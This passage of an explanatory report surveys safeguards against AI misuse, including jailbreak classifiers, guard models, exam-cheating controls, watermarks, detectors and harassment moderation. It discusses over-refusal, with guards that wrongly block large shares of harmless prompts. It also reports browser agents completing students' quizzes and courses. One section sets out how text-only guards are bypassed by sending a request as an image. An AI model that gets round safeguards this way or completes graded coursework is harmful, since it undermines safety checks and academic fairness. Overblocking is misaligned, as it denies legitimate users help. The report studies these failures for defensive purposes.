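| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest result. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The final system is probably more secure than the older design, but the figure for it is based on a single discovery. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. No tester got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

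The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which classifiers scored live traffic without blocking it. Anthropic's summary reports this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper counts flagged queries as a share of all queries. The difference hardly changes the estimate of the false positive rate, because almost all traffic is harmless. But since the count includes both attacks and harmless queries, nobody can work out the system's precision, which is the share of the 500 queries flagged in every million that were real attacks.

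Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system, but that comparison uses the uncertain figure of 0.38 points from the sample of 5,000. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. Compared with that rate, the drop is a little under a third.

### An open guard model and its errors

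Companies without Anthropic's resources can use a classifier such as HaloGuard, which Astroware AI released in July 2026. Its two versions have 800 million and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both are small by current standards. HaloGuard screens only prompts, so it can't catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request.

HaloGuard uses Anthropic's method but applies it to far more kinds of harm. Its constitution covers 29 areas of harm, including harassment and bullying, non-consensual sexual content, and weapons and firearms. For each narrow type of harm, the developers generated a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject, with much of the same vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators examine a fire. Nearly half of the 1.26 million training examples are harmless requests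 close to a forbidden topic.

Averaged over seven public benchmarks, the smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives inconsistent figures for the larger model: 4.7% and 7.7% in one place, 3.5% and 9.6% in another. The smaller model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.9 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard and 75.9 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4's scores varied widely between benchmarks. It scored 97.2 on a benchmark of plainly harmful requests and 51.3 on one drawn from users' conversations with a chatbot.

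A classifier with a 4.3% false positive rate would block 43,000 of every million harmless prompts. Real traffic contains fewer borderline requests than these benchmarks do, so the number in practice would probably be lower. Still, a company that wanted to block prompts automatically would need a much lower rate, or a second stage to check flagged prompts.

The developers argue that the miss rate is exaggerated. They reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. Correcting those would cut the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. They reclassified one prompt, which asked for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", as safe because they considered it a language exercise with no target. But someone who wanted insulting messages to send to a former colleague could enter almost the same prompt without naming her. Whether the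 guard made a mistake depends on facts that are not in the prompt, and the developers settled the question by applying their own rules.

HaloGuard's error rates are available by benchmark and by language, but not by type of harm. The language results for the smaller model vary enormously:

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
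| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script languages | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic languages | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Someone who writes in Hindi or Thai could find the guard close to unusable. The larger model still flagged 61% of harmless Indic prompts and 53% of Southeast Asian ones. An early version was trained on data in which only the harmful examples had translations, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated harmless examples too, but coverage of these two language groups remained relatively thin. The choice of test accounts for part of the problem, since even in English 22.1% of harmless prompts were flagged on this test, compared with 4.3% on the seven benchmarks.

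### What carries over to the four misuses

Anthropic's published results contain almost nothing about cheating, harassment, intimate deepfakes or guns. Anthropic trained its chemical-weapons classifiers to let some of these requests through. The list of "harmless" topics includes making a gun at home and creating a non-consensual deepfake, because the engineers wanted the classifiers to react only to chemical weapons. The model's trained refusals and other safeguards were supposed to handle the rest. Tests of the successor likewise used only questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

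The method should transfer to other kinds of misuse more easily than the reported results. A developer could write a constitution for harassment and generate examples from it, as HaloGuard's developers did. But instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and the text alone shows the danger. Whether a request involves harassment or cheating depends largely on facts outside the text. HaloGuard has no category named for exam cheating.

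Written instructions for making firearms are probably the closest match to chemical weapons, since the harmful detail appears in the reply. The 26% false positive rate on expert chemistry suggests that a licensed gunsmith or an engineer might be blocked far more often than other users. Printable gun files and pictures need other kinds of detector. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check the output of its image and video generators step by step, but reports no error rates for this in its account of the tool.

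### Separating the guard's refusals from the model's

When a company puts a guard in front of a chatbot and the combination refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests, the chatbot might have refused most of them on its own, but the guard tends to get the credit. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured what share of the refusals came from the guard. When a guard blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the chatbot never runs, so any refusal without that message must have come from the chatbot.

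Researchers tested an open guard called WildGuard in front of two open-weight models, with 100 harmful prompts in each condition. When the attacker disguised the request in text, the guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the researchers instead gave the guard the original request and the model the disguised one, the guard blocked 98 prompts and its share rose to 99%. No real operator has access to the undisguised request, but the researchers found that some published testing software makes it easy to supply by accident. A guard could therefore be advertised to buyers with results it could never achieve in use.

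The guard's share fell to 0% when the attacker supplied the request as an image. The researchers wrote the harmful request in plain words, turned it into an image and sent it with a neutral line of text asking the model to answer the question shown.

| Guard | Blocked as text | Blocked as an image |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
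| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The text-only guards also let through every harmless request that arrived as an image. The software discarded each picture before calling the guard, so the guard scored only the remaining neutral line of text.

A classifier can score perfectly on harmful text and still block many harmless requests. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests, but Zhang and colleagues' results imply that it also blocked about 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, and 13 of 100 ordinary ones. The corresponding figures for Llama Guard 3 were about 10 and 1. The samples were small, and the team does not claim that the exact rates would hold elsewhere.

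The harm caused by a guard's inability to process images depends on the model behind it. One model in the study refused most of the harmful requests unaided, so attacks by image rarely succeeded even when the guard didn't help. Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests with no guard. That figure stayed about the same with either text-only guard (59% and 61%) but fell to 2% with the guard that could process images.

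The gap affects everyday misuse as well as deliberate attacks. If a student photographs an exam question and types "solve this", a text-only guard can screen only those two words. The gpt-oss-safeguard models would have the same problem, since OpenAI lists them as text-only.

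## Exam cheating

Being able to read a photographed exam question hardly helps software distinguish cheating from studying. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) describes Wang Yuxin, a final-year school student in Tianjin who marks her practice papers, photographs the questions she got wrong and uploads them to an AI tool. She asks it to explain the topics and write similar questions. A candidate with a hidden phone could upload the same kind of photo during the real exam, and even the wording of the question could match, because teachers reuse questions.

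Honest requests for help with exam-style questions are extremely common. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites figures showing that college-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning. A model trained to refuse anything resembling an exam question would wrongly refuse a huge number of requests, mostly from people who were revising.

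### Evidence from outside the question

A provider has to look for signs of cheating in the circumstances of a request. The time of the request is a good signal when a whole country takes the same exam at publicly known hours. It is nearly useless for university exams, which are held at different times, because some students are always revising while others are taking an exam.

A photo reveals more about where a question came from than typed text does. Printed question numbers, marks in the margin and a box for the candidate's name all suggest an exam paper, but mock papers and past papers have them too. Comparing uploads with the real questions would be a stronger check. However, an exam board would have to give secret papers to private companies in advance, or send them out once the exam had started and rely on the companies to load them within minutes.

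A university-provided account is good evidence that the user is a student or staff member, and the university could set its own rules for the account. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) describes a course-specific assistant built for undergraduate econometrics. A teacher who controls such an assistant could switch it off during a test, but a student who wants to cheat can open a personal account in another tab.

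The best evidence of cheating is available when a model works as an *agent*, operating a browser or a computer for the user. An agent working inside a testing site has access to the web address, the countdown timer, the instructions on the page and the submit button, which is far more than a chatbot gets from a pasted question. It may still be unable to tell a practice quiz from a graded one, or a student from a teacher checking that the quiz works.

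### China's gaokao shutdowns

China has the largest test of the first two signals, time and the photographed paper. The gaokao, the national university entrance exam held every June, is effectively the only way into university for most school leavers. About 13.35 million people took it in 2025, and 12.9 million registered in 2026. In both years, the leading Chinese chatbots stopped answering photographed exam questions during the exam.

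| App and company | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Suspended photo recognition | Refused a mock paper |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Refused every image | Limited some exam functions |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Refused test papers, accepted other images | Refused a mock paper |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Refused test papers, accepted other images | Refused a mock paper, accepted other images |
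| DeepSeek | Withdrew features at set hours | Refused a mock paper |

The 2025 restrictions applied during exam hours from 7 to 10 June, Ding (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. The apps differed in how much they blocked. Doubao would still identify a landscape, while Kimi gave the same notice in reply to any picture, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). TMTPost's *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (2025) reports that some apps also blocked text that mentioned the gaokao or particular exam subjects, and that DeepSeek was the strictest, although it gave fairly good answers to more general prompts.

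Most users got a polite explanation. Yuanbao's notice said that the function was unavailable during gaokao hours for fairness and wished candidates success, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025). Some Doubao users were told that question answering was suspended for the exam, but others were told only that their picture broke the rules.

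The companies did this again in 2026, with more warning. In late May the state broadcaster CCTV contacted the main platforms, and all of them said they would stay open but put special controls on exam-related features, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). The blocks would apply only while candidates were sitting papers. Homework apps for younger children would restrict question answering during the same hours.

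On the first morning of the gaokao, two journalists in Shenzhen sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper at 8:30, before the exam began (伍 and 霍, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*). On an iPhone, Doubao replied that its photo question-answering function was closed for fairness and would return after each session. On a Huawei phone, it said that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed, without indicating that the exam was the reason. Doubao's block evidently didn't depend on matching the real questions, because it stopped a mock paper before the exam began. After the exam started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused the mock paper.

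Accounts differ on how much the 2026 restrictions covered. 邢 (2026), in *高考AI“限时静音”背后*, lists question analysis and essay writing among the functions that Doubao, Yuanbao and others disabled. 王 (2026), in *大厂AI，激战高考*, reports that ordinary text chat still worked, as did recognition of scenery and food. Both could be true if the apps still allowed ordinary chat but refused requests that looked like exam essays.

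It is also unclear whether the government ordered the restrictions. Officials had told the industry, in general terms, to prevent AI cheating. But when Red Star News, a Chinese outlet, asked in May 2026, Doubao's customer service said it had not yet received official notice, and Baidu said it had received no directive about its Wenxin model. *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026) nevertheless lists Wenxin among the restricted models and describes the restrictions as an industry consensus.

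### What a blanket rule buys

The shutdown has high recall within a narrow window, because an app that refuses every photographed test question between nine and half past eleven also refuses the few that come from cheats. It refuses regardless of intent, which is sensible because cheats would also deny that their questions came from an exam. TechSpot reported that in 2025, Doubao gave the same reply to users who insisted that their question had nothing to do with an exam.

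When AI apps block photographed questions during gaokao hours, almost everyone they block is innocent. Suppose people send the apps a million photographed questions in those hours, and 100 come from cheats. Blocking them all gives a recall of 100% but a precision of 0.01%. The real number of cheats may be lower. TMTPost knew of no publicly reported case of AI-enabled cheating in the gaokao, so nobody can say how many attempts the rule has stopped. For children's homework apps, precision must be roughly zero, because the children are too young to sit the exam.

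University students complained loudest in 2025, because many had their own finals in the same week. One wrote on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that without picture uploads on DeepSeek "I have to download ChatGPT again". The rule's other weakness is that foreign models could still answer gaokao questions, as could open-weight models on someone's own computer. Recall may be close to perfect within the participating apps, but it is much lower across all the AI tools a determined cheat could use.

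张 and colleagues worry that someone could photograph the paper in the exam room and send the picture to a helper, who would put it to a chatbot and send back the answers. The cheat would first have to get a camera past security and a message past the signal jammers. Shan (2026), in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, notes that bringing a phone, smart watch or smart glasses into the room counts as cheating, even if the device is switched off. The chatbot block is a backup for those controls. Shan quotes Xie Yongjiang, a scholar of internet law, who argues that AI could magnify the smallest loophole in an exam's organisation, so closing off the possibility is worthwhile. Some Chinese internet users replied that exam security was already strict enough.

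Xie's argument is more convincing for the gaokao, mainly because each mistake does so little harm. A wrongly blocked user has to wait until lunchtime, but doesn't lose an account or face an accusation. In 2026, a candidate who was upset after one exam could still chat to an app before the next, as 王 describes a candidate doing in 2025 after a bad physics exam. The argument depends on the gaokao being a single exam with known hours and very high stakes. A provider that applied the same rule to every university exam in the world would have to leave the block on permanently.

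### Modes that teach instead of answering

American companies have mostly taken a different approach, offering students a mode that guides them through a problem. OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. OpenAI's team accepts that the standard version can work as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). Study mode breaks a problem into steps, checks the student's understanding and provides practice. Claude's Learning Mode also responds with guiding questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*.

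At launch, study mode was the ordinary model with extra instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing study mode* that this caused inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Results also depended on the underlying model. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT’s Study Mode*, Furze (2025) tried a specialist mathematics problem with the default model and with the o3 reasoning model, which came with a $20-a-month subscription. O3 briefly prompted the student to recall earlier material, while the default model gave more and more small steps.

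Study mode doesn't stop cheating, because students can leave it off. It is meant for students who want to learn, so it should be judged by whether it helps them learn.

OpenAI ran a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams. One group studied with resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off, and two groups got versions of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics than the group without AI. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into the time students spent on it.

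One clear gain out of two is a modest result. The most important comparison here is between study mode and ordinary ChatGPT, which these students would otherwise use, but the trial can't make it because the control group had no chatbot. OpenAI argues that exam scores are too narrow a measure and is developing a broader set of measures, which researchers are studying with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is openly cynical about a company that needs a new measure to show that its product works. The cynicism is understandable, but OpenAI is right that a single exam can't show whether learning lasts.

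In a study of ordinary ChatGPT, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the computer labs allowed AI and half forbade it, and proctors watched both. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

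Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the other group, which averaged 50.0%. Whether the advantage lasted seemed to depend on how students had used the AI. Those who asked ChatGPT to explain things kept their advantage. Those who had it write the essay handed in better essays that day, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better than the other group's.

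This is encouraging for the idea behind study modes, but students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the ones who had it do the writing may have been less interested from the start. They also made up only 9% of the AI users, which by a rough calculation is about seven people.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered teacher-designed hints, or no AI. Practice scores rose with both chatbots. Once the AI was taken away, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had received hints did about as well as that group. This is the best evidence that a guiding mode prevents harm, though it doesn't show that students would choose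 that mode if the plain one were easily available.

Trials of more heavily managed systems provide even weaker evidence about a consumer product. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British maths classes in which a human tutor supervised the AI's tutoring sessions.

### Agents that complete the coursework

Agents pose a threat to online courses that chatbots do not, because the student no longer has to copy anything. Many courses run on a *learning management system*, a website such as Canvas, Moodle or Brightspace where teachers post material and students take quizzes and hand in work. The login used to keep AI services out, but an assistant built into the browser can read whatever is on the screen once the student has logged in.

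Teachers who tested AI agents on online quizzes in 2025 met little resistance. Norman (2025), in *Perplexity Comet and online quizzes*, opened a quiz in a Brightspace test course using Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, and asked the assistant for the answers. Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, tried Comet's student mode in a free Canvas account and reports that it "jumped right into completing quizzes". Scapin (2026), in *Agentic AI Can Complete Whole Courses for Students. Now What?*, describes Einstein, an agent available by March 2026 that logs into Canvas and completes entire online courses.

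When a student posted a demonstration of Perplexity's Comet finishing a quiz, the company's chief executive replied, "Absolutely don't do this", according to Pangram's *Cheating beyond ChatGPT*. Yet Mills cites an open letter accusing the company of advertising how easy cheating was. Mills also knew of nothing that any of the big AI companies had done to stop their agents from completing coursework. The tests were small and the products change every few weeks, so the results can't establish how today's agents behave. They do show that companies released agents to students before getting them to refuse the most obvious misuse.

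Google once paused a "homework help" button in its Chrome browser after teachers complained and *The Washington Post* covered the story. A reader of Mills's essay objected that Google had only moved the button deeper into the menus.

Mills lists several possible fixes. AI companies could instruct their agents not to complete work while logged into a student account. They could also label agents so that websites can recognise and block them. Learning management systems could look for patterns of agent activity, and campuses could block known agentic browsers on their networks. When a user asked Instructure, the maker of Canvas, to block agents from logging in for students, the company marked the request "Will not consider".

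The first of these is the most promising because it would burden honest users so little. Students who want a concept explained can still ask a chatbot, and almost all of them can click "submit" themselves. The main exception is disabled students who rely on an agent to use a badly designed website, and a sensible rule would let the agent navigate and enter the student's own answers. The weakness, as with the gaokao, is that somebody else can build a cheating agent on an open-weight model if the major companies refuse. It is also hard for a website to detect an agent that controls the mouse and keyboard as a person would.

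### Watermarks in text

If neither the model nor the agent refuses, a school is left with the finished work to examine. One way to trace that work to a model is a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that the provider adds as the model generates text.

A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary and picking one of the likelier ones. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) describes the best-known design for watermarking this text. Software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random and changes with each token. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model picks as usual. Where several words would do equally well, it tends to pick a green one, and readers don't notice the difference.

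Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If the lists are of equal size, human writing should land on green about half the time. For a passage of T tokens, G of them green, the test is:

z = (G − 0.5 × T) / √(0.25 × T)

The z-score measures how far the count of green tokens is from the count expected by chance, in standard deviations. Suppose the bonus raises the green share to 70%. A 200-token passage will then have about 140 green tokens, where chance would give 100, so z is about 5.7. A human writer would reach that score roughly once in 130 million passages. A 20-token answer with the same share has 14 green tokens, which is too little evidence because about one human answer in 17 would have at least that many by chance.

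Paraphrasing weakens the pattern because each list depends on the token before it, so changing one word also changes the list for the next. If rewriting brings the green share down to 60%, the 200-token passage has a z of only 2.8. A few human essays in every thousand would match that, which is far too many to justify an accusation. A longer text can compensate, since 800 tokens at 60% bring z back to 5.7. In a follow-up study the same year, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark after people had thoroughly rewritten the text, at a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 100,000.

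Watermarking works much better for long essays than for exams. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which is too short to carry a detectable watermark. A line of algebra usually has one correct continuation, so the bonus that a watermark gives certain tokens either changes nothing or introduces a mistake.

Watermarks also require the provider's cooperation. Google has used one, called SynthID, on Gemini's text. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated answers no worse with the watermark in a test on nearly 20 million live responses. OpenAI had built a text watermark by then but held it back. It said the method worked well against light paraphrasing but poorly against translation or rewriting by another model, and it worried that watermarking could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave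 the watermark out.

### Detectors and their errors

Most schools that check for AI writing use a detector that doesn't need a watermark. The detector is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing, and its result is a statistical guess based on style.

Early detectors of AI-written text were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a chatbot wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, a detector with these error rates would flag 52 of them and 72 of the 800 that students wrote themselves, so most of the flagged students would be innocent.

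Commercial detectors of AI text have improved considerably. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that three of them, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, outperformed an older open-source model. Pangram's false positive and miss rates were both close to zero, and it alone could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. It also remained accurate on short passages and on AI text disguised by "humanizer" rewriting tools.

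A false positive rate of 0.5% is good, but a detector with that rate still needs to be used with care. If a university screens 50,000 essays, of which 10,000 are AI-written, a detector with this rate and near-perfect recall would have a precision of about 98%. It would also flag 200 honest students, each of whom may face a disciplinary hearing with no way to prove that they wrote their own essay.

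Detectors may wrongly flag some groups of students more often than others. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language test, mostly by Chinese speakers. On average the detectors called 61% of them AI-generated, although they were nearly perfect on essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because those detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. The bias seems avoidable. In 2024, researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, built detectors using a large and carefully chosen sample of GRE essays, and found no sign that they disadvantaged non-native speakers. But ETS tested its detectors on the same kind of essay it had built them for. A university with many international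 students should test any detector it buys on those students' writing before relying on it.

People who often use chatbots for writing can also be good at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked such people to judge 300 articles, half of them written by AI, and the majority vote of five readers was wrong about only one. Few schools could have five experts read every essay, but the result suggests that an experienced human reader is worth having when a student disputes a flag.

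Even a perfect detector could show only whether AI wrote the text, not whether the teacher allowed the help. It would also miss a student who got the whole argument from a chatbot and rewrote it in their own words. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about 70% of the students who were allowed AI used it, but the share of text that a detector flagged rose by only 22 percentage points, because many of them had asked for explanations and written the essay themselves.

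### Providers or exam design

Mills argues that leaving this to individual teachers makes no sense. Companies released the agents without guardrails, and a teacher can't redesign a course around tools that change every month. Making the assignments more interesting won't help much either, since a student who hands everything to an agent may never read them. Not every course can go back to the classroom. In 2023, 57% of California community college courses were fully online, and many of the students taking them have jobs, families or disabilities that keep them off campus.

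The usual reply is that schools should change how they assess students. NTU's *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025) argues that the gaokao shutdown is a reason to rethink exams, and other educators favour supervised writing in class. This reply is stronger where the work can be supervised. Banning phones from the room works against every model, including open-weight ones, and doesn't require anyone to guess a student's intent. Teachers can also ask students to explain their essays aloud, which takes time but tests what the grade is supposed to certify.

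The provider of an ordinary chatbot can't usefully do much more, because any rule strict enough to stop the student in the exam would also stop Wang Yuxin from correcting her mistakes at home. Punishing users afterwards could penalize honest students too, and cheating is far less serious than the danger to others that leads a company to contact the police. Providers can do more about agents. When software is logged into a student's account and about to submit a graded quiz, the provider has most of the evidence it needs, and if the software refuses, an honest student only has to click the submit button themselves.

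## Harassment and harassment campaigns

Whether messages are harassment depends on whether the recipient wants them, whereas exam cheating depends on where the student is. The recipient never appears in the chat, and how a provider can learn about them depends on the scale of the harassment.

A single abusive message is often recognizable from its wording, and a text classifier can score it almost instantly. If a man sends a woman mild messages every day, the provider has to look at his whole conversation and account history. When fifty accounts attack one person, each account's history shows only a small part of the campaign, so investigators have to link the accounts to one another and to posts on other platforms.

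### Abusive wording in a single message

Many abuse classifiers come from social media moderation. They score a message for toxicity, or for narrower categories such as hate and harassment. A toxicity score roughly measures how offensive the wording is, which is a poor guide to whether someone is being harassed.

A toxicity classifier can give a high score to a novelist's dialogue for a school bully, or to a request from a woman who pastes in the messages she has received and asks how to report them, because her request contains her harasser's words. It can also miss harassment that contains no rude words, such as "I know which bus your daughter takes." A false complaint to someone's employer looks like any other complaint, and a file of a target's address, workplace and car registration could look like an insurance form.

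In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in five commercial moderation services. They ran the tests in 2024 on collections split evenly between hateful and harmless text. The hate was mostly explicit in a collection of long online comments, while in another collection it was mostly implicit and relied on stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | Explicit: harmless text flagged | Explicit: hateful text missed | Implicit: harmless text flagged | Implicit: hateful text missed |
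|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

All five services missed more of the hate when it was implicit, and two of them missed more than half.

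Amazon's service catches more explicitly hateful comments than Perspective, largely because the two services use different thresholds for flagging. Given one hateful and one harmless comment at random, each service scored the hateful one higher about 97% of the time. If 2% of the comments on a site were hateful, about 33% of Perspective's flags would be correct, compared with about 20% of Amazon's. A site that deletes flagged comments automatically might therefore prefer Perspective, even though it misses more hateful comments.

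These figures are two years old, and companies update their services. They also cover hatred of groups, and the error rates for personal harassment could be quite different, because a man who insults a former colleague may never mention her race or religion.

The services were less accurate for some groups than for others, partly because they often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate. One test used 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic. Google's service classed 385 as toxic, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services flagged too much harmless content related to LGBTQIA+ people while missing implicit hate against them. A filter can therefore delete posts by the people it is supposed to protect and let through abuse against them. Earlier research that the team cites found that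 features of African-American English were also more strongly associated with hate labels.

Moderation also tends to work worse outside English, though Hartmann and colleagues give no rates for this. HaloGuard's high false positive rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages suggest that the gap can be large, but those rates cover every kind of harm, not just harassment.

Classifiers do especially badly with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted community use among themselves in friendship or pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. People from the relevant communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly every system scored below zero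 on the slur reclaimed in Black communities.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though the comparison is a little unfair because its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not free-standing posts. The other systems also did poorly. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

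Clearer instructions are only a partial fix. Telling ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, that reclaimed language did not break the rules raised its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also made the model more lenient towards real abuse, as its average violation score fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts and by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had not become any better at distinguishing the two. That seems slightly harsh, since the score fell more for reclaimed posts, but a site using the new instruction would still let more abuse through.

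The people judging the posts also had an advantage because they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A classifier on a real platform usually doesn't have that information.

### Twenty ordinary requests

Suppose a man sends a chatbot twenty requests over seven weeks, all connected with a former colleague called Anna.

| Week | What he asks for | An innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
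| 1–2 | Six friendlier versions of a message asking her to meet | He is shy |
| 3 | Three opinions on why someone stops replying, one quoting her answer: "Please don't contact me again" | He is hurt |
| 4 | Four answers about opening hours and class times at gyms in one district | He wants to get fit |
| 5 | Two explanations of how to open a new email account | He gets too much spam |
| 6 | Three travel times between an office, a gym and a residential street | He is planning his commute |
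| 7 | Two short notes, one complimenting her new haircut | He is being kind |

None of these messages, classified on its own, would justify a block. Together they suggest that Anna has told a man to stop, and that he is following her and opening a new account to reach her. Her quoted reply is the most important evidence because it shows that she does not want the contact, and after week 3 even a compliment about her hair is alarming.

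A provider could try to combine the weak signals automatically. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a stalker, and each of the twenty requests is 1.5 times as likely to come from a stalker as from anyone else. If the requests count as independent evidence, they multiply the odds that this man is a stalker by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, which raises the probability to only about 3%. If each request is instead twice as likely to come from a stalker, the probability is about 91%.

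Nobody could measure those ratios precisely enough to know which answer to believe. The requests also aren't independent, since anyone thinking of joining a gym will ask several questions about gyms. A combined score is therefore best used to choose which accounts a person should review.

Two existing tools could help. The account summaries that Sumers and colleagues developed at Anthropic could show a reviewer Anna's reply and the later requests together. OpenAI's safety context carries warning signs from one conversation to the next, although the published tests covered self-harm and violence. Neither tool would work if the man split his requests between two companies' chatbots.

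This kind of monitoring also intrudes on everyone else, because software can't find the man writing about Anna without tracking what every user writes about other people. Most users who repeatedly write about an ex are probably just heartbroken.

### Chatbots in stalking cases

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats against 11 victims, several of whom worked at gyms. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), he turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations, and moved on to another city when gyms banned him. The indictment also described how he relied on a chatbot's advice while stalking them. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in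 prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

Dadig treated the chatbot, ChatGPT, as a "therapist" and "best friend", according to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*. Prosecutors alleged that it encouraged him to carry on with his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. But Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* makes clear that the claim of encouragement comes from Dadig himself, so it is weak evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

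If Dadig's account is roughly right, a filter that checks each message separately would have been little use. Advice to ignore critics and go to the gym is harmless for almost anyone. It was dangerous advice to give him because of what he was doing to the women he met there, and the provider could have known about that only if he had described it in his chats.

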